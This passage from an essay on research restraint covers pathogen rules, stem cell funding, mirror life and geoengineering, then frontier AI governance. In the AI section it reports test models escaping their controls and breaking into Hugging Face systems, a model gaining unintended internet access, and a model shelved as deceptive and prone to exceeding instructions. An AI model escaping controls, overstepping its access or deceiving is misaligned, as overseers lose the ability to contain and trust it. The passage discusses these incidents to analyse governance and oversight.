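Even people who want strict controls disagree about the July policy. Marc Lipsitch, who supported the 2014 pause, said agencies' implementation of the policy could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought officials intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious diseases. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes both.

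Lipsitch's worry fits the policy's wording. For example, vaccine researchers often adapt a human virus to infect mice. This changes the virus's host range, which is one of the seven outcomes. A sensible reviewer would probably decide that the mouse virus posed no serious threat to society, but a nervous university might stop the work before a reviewer could decide. The definition of a risk mitigation plan is also confusing. Officials write that it isn't a plan for allowing "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, yet scientists must write one before an agency can fund that research.

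Gronvall's claim about intention is harder to assess. The policy expressly allows essential vaccines and treatments, and NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, presented it as a "paradigm shift" towards judging research by its risks, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. But a policy can have a chilling effect without bad intentions. A young scientist who can't tell whether her project is legal may choose another field, and no official will record that as an effect of the policy.

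The American Society for Microbiology objects to both the ban and its breadth. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the policy was a step towards getting other countries to meet American safety standards. In the United States, though, he would rather spend money on facilities and training than prohibit research that might prevent or treat disease.

Better facilities would reduce accidents, and they would help with natural pathogens too. But they would not prevent the publication of dangerous knowledge, and they would do very little to stop a trained insider who wants to cause harm. Whether they are enough for the riskiest experiments depends on whose estimate of the danger is right. If Fouchier's estimate were right, good containment would make a ban pointless. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, a laboratory that cut its chance of an infection tenfold would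 still have up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic each year.

### What earlier rules cost

The select agent laws offer some evidence on how much outside rules slow research. In 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the laws. They counted published papers, left out types that the rules wouldn't affect, such as review articles, and divided the totals by the funding recorded in two databases. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the laws didn't regulate. *Pathogen Security* gives their results, from which one can work out how much the cost per paper rose:

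| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues concluded that research on select agents had become roughly two to five times as expensive, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show That the USA PATRIOT Act*. Papers on an unregulated bacterium also became more expensive, so something other than the rules was raising costs. Dividing by that increase leaves the cost of a paper about 3.7 times as high for anthrax and 1.5 times as high for Ebola.

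Even these lower figures probably exaggerate the effect of the rules. Funding for bioterrorism research grew enormously after the anthrax letters, and a sudden increase in funding often pays for buildings and equipment before it produces papers. *Pathogen Security* also points out that the study didn't account for the kind of research being done. An animal trial of a vaccine costs far more than a test-tube experiment, but each might produce one paper. Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their data were soft.

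Overall, the laws didn't drive scientists out of the field. After 2002, more papers were published on both organisms, by more people and more organisations. The extra funding seems to have outweighed the burden of the rules, so the study doesn't show what happens when a government adds restrictions without adding money, let alone when it bans an experiment altogether. It suggests that a government that wants both safety and vaccines may have to pay a good deal more for the same amount of research.

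### Did the rules make anyone safer?

Dias and colleagues used data on papers and funding to measure how the rules affected research. Those data can't show whether the rules reduced the risk, which is much harder to measure.

The effect of a ban is easiest to estimate, because a laboratory that doesn't do an experiment can't have an accident with it. Suppose that the 2014 pause stopped ten laboratories from doing such work for three years, and that nobody else did it instead. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per laboratory-year, the pause would have removed a 0.3% to 3% chance of a pandemic. On Fouchier's estimate, it would have removed a chance of about one in a billion. The pause could therefore have been one of the best public health measures of the decade, or it could have had almost no benefit. No pandemic resulted from such work, which is consistent with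 both estimates.

One could judge whether rules make permitted research safer by counting infections among laboratory staff. But laboratories file reports on select agents because the rules require them to, so those reports include no comparable figures from before the rules.

Infections are also so rare that even if a new rule halved the risk, a decade of good records from 300 high-containment laboratories couldn't settle whether it had worked. At a rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year, those laboratories would have about six infections in ten years without the rule and about three with it. But even if the rule had no effect, there would be roughly a 15% chance of seeing three or fewer.

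Reports of lost or released select agents are far more common than infections, so they would be more useful for judging whether a rule worked. If such reports fell by half after a new rule, the drop would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers would still need to check, through inspections or anonymous surveys, whether staff were having fewer accidents or just reporting fewer of them.

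## Does restraint hold when someone else can do the work?

The estimate that the 2014 pause removed a 0.3% to 3% chance of a pandemic assumed that nobody else did the experiments. If laboratories abroad had taken them up, or a private donor had paid for them, most of that benefit could have disappeared. Displacement is the movement of restricted research to another country, funder or kind of institution. Some of the best measurements of it come from research on human embryonic stem cells, which posed no risk of catastrophe.

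### Limits on stem cell funding

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the more than 200 cell types in the human body, so scientists hoped they would lead to new treatments. But obtaining them meant destroying embryos, which many Americans considered wrong. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal money for research on existing cell lines, but not for making or studying new ones. Companies, charities and state governments could still fund that work.

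Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tried to estimate how much this policy had reduced American research on embryonic stem cells. They compared the field with RNA interference, a way of switching genes off, which the policy didn't cover. They needed a comparison because the stem cell field was only three years old and growing everywhere, so counting papers before and after the policy wouldn't have shown its effect. RNA interference suited the comparison because it also dates from an American breakthrough in 1998, and its methods are different enough that a stem cell researcher couldn't easily switch to it. The researchers counted the later papers that cited 16 founding papers on embryonic stem cells and those that cited 51 on RNA interference, separately for American and foreign authors.

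To illustrate the comparison, suppose that American and foreign papers on RNA interference both doubled, from 100 a year to 200. If foreign stem cell papers also doubled from 100 to 200, one would expect American ones to do the same. If American ones rose only to 120, they would be 40% below the expected 200, even though American scientists were publishing more stem cell papers than before.

The actual shortfall was 35% to 40% over the whole period. It reached 59% in 2002 and 2003, then averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was too small to distinguish from chance, though it may not have disappeared. The shortfall in American work was already 51% in 2001. Papers take six months to a year to appear, so a policy announced that August can't explain most of it. Since the 2000 election, scientists hadn't known whether the new president would fund them at all, and this uncertainty may have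 caused much of the early shortfall.

The recovery depended on who could find other money. Scientists at the 25 leading research universities caught up almost completely after 2003, but those at other American institutions only partly caught up. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. Anyone who used both federal and private money had to keep two separate laboratories, which is much easier for a rich university. Americans could also get around the limits by working with foreign colleagues. Papers by Americans alone fell furthest behind, while those they wrote with foreign co-authors fell behind only in 2001.

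Some scientists seem to have changed what they studied instead. When Furman and colleagues used research on adult and animal stem cells as the comparison, a clear American shortfall remained only in 2002 and 2003. They suspect that scientists who couldn't get funding for human embryonic cells had moved into these neighbouring fields, which would have lowered both sides of the comparison in a similar way. A regulator would welcome this kind of displacement, such as when a virologist switches from a dangerous virus to a harmless relative.

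In a later study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) found that the policy had no significant overall effect between 2001 and 2010. Americans contributed to 34% of the 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells, the same as their share of RNA interference papers. But only 42 of those papers, about 2%, appeared in the first five years after the 1998 discovery, so even a severe early shortfall would barely affect the count for the whole decade. Vakili and colleagues also noticed an early lag, and together the two studies suggest a sharp but temporary loss.

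Both studies compare Americans with foreigners, and the policy may have affected the foreigners too. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries. If laboratories abroad expanded for that reason, part of the apparent American shortfall was growth elsewhere. That would be a bad outcome for anyone who wanted less of the research worldwide.

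### Lessons for bans on funding

A funding ban in one country can remove only part of a field's research, even if nobody else takes up the abandoned work. If Americans do a third of the research and a ban cuts their output by 40%, the world's total falls by about 13%. In the model of competing teams, that lengthens the average wait for a discovery by about 15%, for example from six years to nearly seven.

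Laws that also cover privately funded research seem to have a larger effect. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries, including Germany, Japan and France, whose laws or prevailing norms constrained embryonic stem cell research, typically by making it illegal. These countries produced 25% of the papers on RNA interference and 28% of those on other stem cells, but only 11% of those on embryonic stem cells. Some of the difference probably reflects public attitudes that would have discouraged the research anyway. Countries with permissive rules also had a larger share of embryonic stem cell papers than of papers in the other two fields, so some of the work may have been done there instead.

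Dangerous virus research might be harder to move to other funders or laboratories. Rich donors gave money for stem cells because they hoped to cure diseases such as diabetes, and it's hard to imagine them being as keen to make bird flu more transmissible. High-containment laboratories are also expensive and hard to hide. But the consequences are worse if the research does move. When Harvard's donors pay for stem cell research, a president who objects to spending taxpayers' money on destroying embryos still gets at least part of what he wants. Refusing to fund a dangerous virus experiment does nothing to prevent a pandemic if the same experiment goes ahead at an equally risky laboratory.

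### Mirror life

Restraint has a better chance if it begins before anyone can do the work. Mirror life is the clearest current example. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. It could not evolve from existing life, which changes in small steps, so somebody would have to build it.

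Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and a reversed molecule may not fit, just as a left hand doesn't fit a right-hand glove. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the tiny predators that eat bacteria might leave it alone. It wouldn't necessarily starve, because some common bacteria can live on nutrients with no handedness. The fear is that such an organism would spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and crops, with very little to keep its numbers down.

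In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that they could not rule out mirror bacteria causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They didn't think safeguards would be enough. A laboratory could make its bacteria dependent on a nutrient not found in nature, but somebody else could later remove the dependence. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. The scientists recommended that nobody be permitted to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders announce they won't support it.

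Some of the 38 had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day, and most at first doubted that the danger was serious. This makes their warning more credible than one from people with nothing to give up, though giving up a distant ambition is a much smaller sacrifice for a scientist than closing a working laboratory. In Think Global Health, two of the signatories pointed out that it was unusual to warn against a technology at least ten years before anybody could build it.

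Other scientists think the danger is exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus for *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria, because the drugs' action doesn't depend on handedness. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, told Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, that nobody knows whether mirror organisms would survive outside controlled conditions. Scientists can study some of these questions with mirror molecules, without making a living organism.

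The case for holding back is good even if the sceptics are probably right. Suppose there is only a 5% chance that mirror bacteria would be as dangerous as the 38 scientists fear. A 5% chance of losing many of the world's species, possibly including humans, is a terrible risk to take for an organism with few known uses. Mirror molecules have promising uses in medicine, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell.

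### Where to stop

At a June 2025 meeting at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, Margaret Buckingham, who chairs the institute's ethics committee, said that research to create mirror life "should not be pursued". Scientists met again in Manchester that September, and the US National Academies held a workshop days later. By then, few people defended creating a mirror organism, but participants disagreed about which earlier steps to forbid.

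Much of the dispute concerns the ribosome, the part of a cell that reads genetic information and assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome could mass-produce mirror proteins, which last longer in the body than ordinary proteins and could be used as drugs. But every living cell needs ribosomes, so making a mirror one would also be a step towards a mirror bacterium. A summary from the National Academies lists the mirror ribosome as a possible red line. Adamala and colleagues would instead prohibit a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell, and they oppose new restrictions on most other mirror molecules. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but told BBC Science Focus he could accept one if nobody ever put it into a cell.

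Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China, has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and says he is still years away. In a commentary in *Nature*, Zhu (2025) compares early limits on his field to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. He notes that nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts, and he would make that achievement the checkpoint. A mirror cell would be much harder to build, so he thinks governments would still have time to write rules after that.

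Whether they would have time depends on what else scientists had made by then. Adamala and colleagues expect that once somebody can build an ordinary bacterium entirely from synthetic parts, the same method would work with mirror parts. If laboratories have already made mirror parts by then, including the ribosome, the interval Zhu relies on could be short. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, argues for drawing the line well before the final step, so that one violation doesn't put the world at risk.

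Both men have an interest in the answer. Zhu's laboratory is building the ribosome that others want to prohibit. Oehm co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins. Broad limits on mirror molecules would hurt the company, but a ban on mirror bacteria would do it little harm. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but they suggest that outsiders should help choose the stopping point. The outsiders should also define it precisely, because vague criteria were of little use in He Jiankui's case.

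### Why early restraint is easier, and why it has to last

BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that no group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism, though the European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), which the research organisation RAND published in November, says that scientists might be able to create mirror life in the next 10 to 30 years. So no company has a product to defend, hardly anyone's career depends on building a mirror bacterium, and a scientist who abstains doesn't fall behind a rival. By contrast, stem cell researchers in 2001 already had the cells, and patients were waiting for treatments.

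This restraint has to hold indefinitely. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) warns that once one viable organism existed, the knowledge to reproduce and modify it could spread quickly. Prevention therefore requires everyone capable of creating mirror life to choose not to. Suppose that, once it becomes feasible, there is a 1% chance each year that somebody creates it anyway. The chance of this happening at least once in 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The yearly chance would probably rise as the work became cheaper. The United Nations' scientific advisory board said in March 2026 that continued progress could enable a wider range of people to try.

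Voluntary agreement is therefore a good start but a poor long-term plan. Fady proposes a global moratorium on research explicitly intended to bring mirror cells closer, followed by conferences to settle the harder cases. The American funding policy of July 2026 would presumably prevent federal money from funding a mirror bacterium, but a company could still fund one itself. Controls on materials would also apply to companies. Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA, and others have discussed legal limits on selling long stretches of it. These rules would be easy to introduce now because they would interfere with so few people.

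### Solar geoengineering

Restraint has worked less well in solar geoengineering, where private companies already have money and equipment. The best-known method would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, as large volcanic eruptions do. Harvard scientists planned to release a small amount of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. They had an outside advisory committee and intended to publish their results. In 2021 they called off a test flight in Sweden that would have released no particles, after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

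Two companies continued. Make Sunsets, a Californian start-up that sells "cooling credits", releases sulphur dioxide from balloons. It first launched them in Mexico, then moved to Nevada after the Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments. This is a clear case of displacement. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, Make Sunsets told American regulators that it had released about 0.1 tons of the gas, and it was still launching balloons in February 2026. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo released roughly 150 million times as much, so these flights don't endanger the climate. The company may not last long. In December 2026, Kloosterman reported in *What happened to Make Sunsets?* that it had 13 months of cash left.

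Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, is much more serious. It had raised $75 million by May 2026 (Hiar, 2026, *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*). It wants to patent its particles and win government contracts to manufacture, spread and monitor them.

The public has had to rely heavily on what Stardust chooses to disclose. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, a tracker of geoengineering tests, reports that in 2023 the company told potential investors it had already tried out "test particles" outdoors at low altitude. The public learned of this from Politico in 2025. Stardust says it was only checking its measuring equipment, with ordinary materials such as the white smoke used in air shows. SRM360 lists this as an experiment, though Stardust doesn't consider it one.

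Stardust became more open in 2026. In April it published its own safety principles, which Hiar's *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (2026) describes as a response to a field with few rules. In May it described its technology in six studies and said it planned to submit them for peer review. Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, promised in *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* (Irvine, 2026) to let independent scientists check the company's claims. Stardust had talked of starting contained tests in the stratosphere as early as April, drawing air into an aircraft so that no particles would escape. However, SRM360 cites later reports that the company has no current plans for outdoor tests.

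Stardust was already raising money in 2023, so Harvard's withdrawal can't have created it. Opposition to the Harvard project began earlier and may have persuaded some investors or engineers that a university was the wrong place for this work, but that is speculation. The withdrawal had a clearer effect on who remains in the field. DW reports that nonprofit and public institutions did most solar geoengineering research until recently, and that commercial start-ups have since entered. When Harvard stopped, outsiders also lost a source of published measurements that might have helped them judge a company's claims.

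The protests may also have taught scientists to keep quiet about outdoor tests. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* notes that experiments visible to the public have met strong pushback. If a harmless test gets cancelled only when it is announced, people who want to run one have a reason not to announce it. A rule that required everyone to register outdoor tests, and let small, safe ones proceed, would weaken that incentive.

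From 2024 to 2026, legislators in many American states introduced bills to ban or tightly regulate outdoor research and deployment, according to the American Academy's primer. Each law would bind start-ups as well as universities, but only within its own state, and a balloon company can move, as Make Sunsets already has.

Still, experimenting is much easier than changing the climate. Stardust hopes to sell to governments, which could refuse to buy or demand inspections first. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. Governments may be the greater worry. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, argues that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage while governance lags. A company's lack of openness would matter far more if a powerful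 state became its customer.

### International agreements

In principle, an international agreement could stop work from moving between countries. Some people have proposed banning mirror bacteria under the Biological Weapons Convention, which is the obvious place to do it. But the convention still has no inspections of the kind that might have exposed Biopreparat, because negotiations to add a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. It also permits peaceful research, so a scientist who built a mirror bacterium out of curiosity could claim to be within the rules. Member states could agree that mirror bacteria have no peaceful use. This would help even without inspections, because no state is currently known to want mirror bacteria.

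In 2022, the World Health Organization published a framework for the responsible use of the life sciences. It offers governments, funders, institutions and scientists guidance on identifying and managing risks from accidents, misuse and dual-use research. Countries can borrow from it when writing laws, which could reduce the legal differences that encourage researchers to move their work. But it is voluntary, so a government that wants to attract dangerous research can ignore it.

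### When displacement defeats restraint

A ban can make the world less safe if the work moves to a less careful laboratory. Suppose a ban stops a laboratory with a 0.1% chance of an escape each year, and the only possible replacement has a 0.5% chance. If *q* is the probability that the replacement takes over the work, the yearly chance of an escape after the ban is *q* × 0.5%, so the ban increases the risk if *q* is above 20%. If the replacement is as careful as the original laboratory, the ban reduces the risk unless a takeover is certain.

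The stem cell limits shifted some work towards a small number of rich universities. If the cells had been dangerous, this might have been safer, because an inspector could visit a few universities more easily than hundreds of scattered laboratories. Limits on virus research might have the same effect if private money went only to well-run institutions, but they would not if the money came from a start-up in a hurry or a defence ministry.

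Restraint is most likely to fail when others already have the skill, the money and a strong reason to do the work themselves, as when states race to build a weapon. If one of these is missing, restraint can delay the work, sometimes for a long time. Even American stem cell researchers, who had all three, needed several years to recover because somebody had to raise the money and build separate laboratories.

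A delay is most useful if people can build defences in the meantime. But Adamala and colleagues think defences against mirror bacteria could offer only limited or local protection, so the years before anyone can make the bacteria would be better spent agreeing where research must stop and controlling the materials.

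## When companies and AI systems do the research

Thousands of careers and enormous investments already depend on the next step in frontier AI, the development of the most capable general-purpose models, while hardly anyone's career depends on building a mirror bacterium. Most of the money in frontier AI is private. Stanford University's AI Index traced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024 to industry. If the US government stopped funding AI research, as it stopped funding dangerous virus experiments, the largest projects would continue.

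A few companies also hold most of the capacity. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the top three. This concentration should make frontier AI easier to control than gene editing, because an inspector would have only a few firms to watch. One firm's restraint could also matter more. In the model of competing teams, if a company with a third of the capacity drops out, the average wait for a discovery grows by half.

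Frontier AI is a hard test for all four views. Its researchers have worried about catastrophe for years, as advocates of research culture would want. Sundaram describes a 2017 conference at Asilomar that produced 23 principles for AI, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Yet in September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the United Nations that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Investors and customers largely decide what the research is for, so reforms of public funding would not affect it. Outside control would need new laws. Sceptics can argue that if one company stops, another will do the same work, although very few others could afford to.

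### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their intended controls and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that on 18 August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for concern, early evidence suggesting that an upcoming model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

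In a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. On 18 November it set out its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before the public can. The staff review matters because a model that writes code and runs experiments inside the company can do harm long before its public release.

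OpenAI also wants structured evidence that a training run is safe before the run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of detailed argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI. Unlike a nuclear operator, whose safety case a regulator can reject, OpenAI both writes its own and decides whether it is good enough.

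OpenAI gave up a product too. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its instructions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. These faults would have mattered most in that kind of work.

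These decisions are evidence of self-governance, but the company gave up little by making them. If OpenAI has a third of the field's capacity, the field loses less than four days' work when OpenAI pauses for 11 days. OpenAI also still had new products to sell, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before it shelved GPT-6.1. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI has shown that it can stop for a week or two, but it is much less clear whether it would stop for a year while its competitors carried on.

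### Who could have compelled OpenAI to stop?

Jackson thinks that OpenAI was right to shelve the model, but that no private company should be responsible for deciding whether to release something potentially dangerous. It isn't clear who could have overruled OpenAI if it had decided to release the model.

One possible way to restrain a company is through an internal safety committee. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that a safety committee of the company's nonprofit parent would have the power to halt a release. That is more authority than most university review boards have over a privately funded experiment. But the committee's members belong to the organisation they are supposed to restrain, so it isn't an outside check.

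American officials had much less power. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act mainly requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. It doesn't require a licence to train or release a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* separates legal requirements from the company's own rules, which go further in places. The pauses seem to fall under the company's own rules. Probably no American official could have ordered them without emergency powers.

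The European Union could have done more about the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It might therefore have kept the model from European customers, but it had no obvious way to stop a training run in the United States.

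Some laws may also fail to cover the models they were meant to regulate. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models his company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer. The European threshold is ten times lower but has the same weakness. Limits on computing power are easy to write into law, but they become a worse guide to danger as training methods improve.

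Even disclosure is largely voluntary. In September OpenAI promised to report simple cases of misbehaviour by its models within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Any employee can flag a case, and can appeal to senior leadership if overruled. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at the company, said the industry had no common framework with explicit standards for disclosure. By contrast, a virologist with a federal grant will have 24 hours to report an unexpectedly dangerous result, and can lose her funding if she doesn't.

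OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for public institutions to evaluate models before release, and for governments and companies to control the pace of development together. The company's interest in shaping these rules doesn't make its proposals wrong, since the scientists at Asilomar in 1975 also wrote strict rules partly because they expected the law to step in. Many scientists want something tougher. In October, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 of them in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

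### Whether safety researchers should leave

If nobody outside a company can stop it, much depends on the people inside. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He told TIME that many of his former colleagues had become almost resigned to the race. He said they thought the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible, even if they saw a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control.

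A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked such people to leave. He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with getting the next model ready to ship. He also doubts that people in these jobs can judge their own position fairly. He himself dismissed warnings about AI for years because he needed to believe that the work he loved was harmless.

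Bengio also offers them somewhere else to work. His nonprofit, LawZero, has no shareholders and is trying to build AI that is safe by design. It has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He has an interest in the answer, since he is asking his readers to consider working for organisations like his. But offering an alternative also makes his advice more practical than only telling them to resign.

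Bengio concedes that staff at the companies have far more information and resources than outsiders. The best argument for staying is that somebody has to use that information and those resources. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its own staff tested it and reported that it was deceptive. If everyone who cared about such behavior had left, the tests might have been easier to pass or their results easier to ignore. One resignation would barely delay the next model, just as Rotblat's departure barely delayed the atomic bomb.

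This argument is stronger the more often managers act on objections. Suppose that a careful tester would object to 90 out of 100 dangerous models, and that her replacement would object to 50. If managers act on half of all objections, she stops 20 more dangerous models than her replacement would. If they act on only one objection in ten, she stops four more. Either way, her reputation may reassure customers and recruits, and her ordinary work may help the company release models sooner. A person who can influence what the company releases therefore has a much better reason to stay than one whose reports are ignored.

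But anyone can tell herself that a replacement would be worse. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes colleagues who were terrified by the systems they were building but felt trapped by the thought that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. A scientist at Biopreparat could have reasoned the same way. Kent wanted physicists to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and safety researchers could similarly write down in advance what would make them resign.

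Joe Benton left Anthropic to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI. He thinks there will be little political will to slow down while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing. He adds that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could face antitrust lawsuits, which the biologists of 1974 didn't have to worry about. His choice avoids part of the dilemma, because an evaluator can use an insider's knowledge without helping to build the next model. But it works only if companies let evaluators in and concerned people remain inside to answer their questions.

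### What outside evaluators can see

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, an unusually detailed outside study of how much AI was speeding up the company's development of better AI. If each model helps build the next, the danger could grow faster than anyone can write rules for it.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to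 try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate from test scores ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

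Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a fair reason if faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous, but a company that only wanted to protect its profits would redact the same passages. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

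The assessment was still worth having, because METR noticed a difference that the public could not have seen. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa writes that in a private version of the same report, the company thought it plausible that the speedup was more than twofold, though its central estimate was slightly below that. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 using one of the report's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic decided how to respond, and on 10 November it said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on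 what it expected from future models.

Anthropic has accepted public criticism before. In May, METR (2026) said that one of the company's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of another review, in October, but made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. An evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill can still be honest, but it might also soften a criticism to be invited back, and readers wouldn't know.

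Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. The rule is sensible but doesn't cover friendship. People like Benton bring knowledge to METR it couldn't easily get elsewhere, but they may one day have to judge former colleagues. CERN's safety reviewers were in a similar position. Several evaluators with different backgrounds would help, and Anthropic says it is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A public body that chose the evaluators and guaranteed their access would help more.

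Outsiders can judge research more easily when they can see the evidence. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on an internal Claude model's results in lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack. An outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, judged that the attack doesn't break the two American standards based on lattice cryptography, though it expects the attack to improve. On 3 December the US standards agency NIST said it remained confident in those standards.

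A cryptographer who distrusts the panel can read the papers, and a computer has checked the proofs, whereas nobody can do the same with METR's redacted evidence. But the panel had a narrower task, because it assessed finished results. It couldn't have prevented anyone from discovering a more damaging attack, and publishing the full evidence for one might have been reckless.

### The European research exemption

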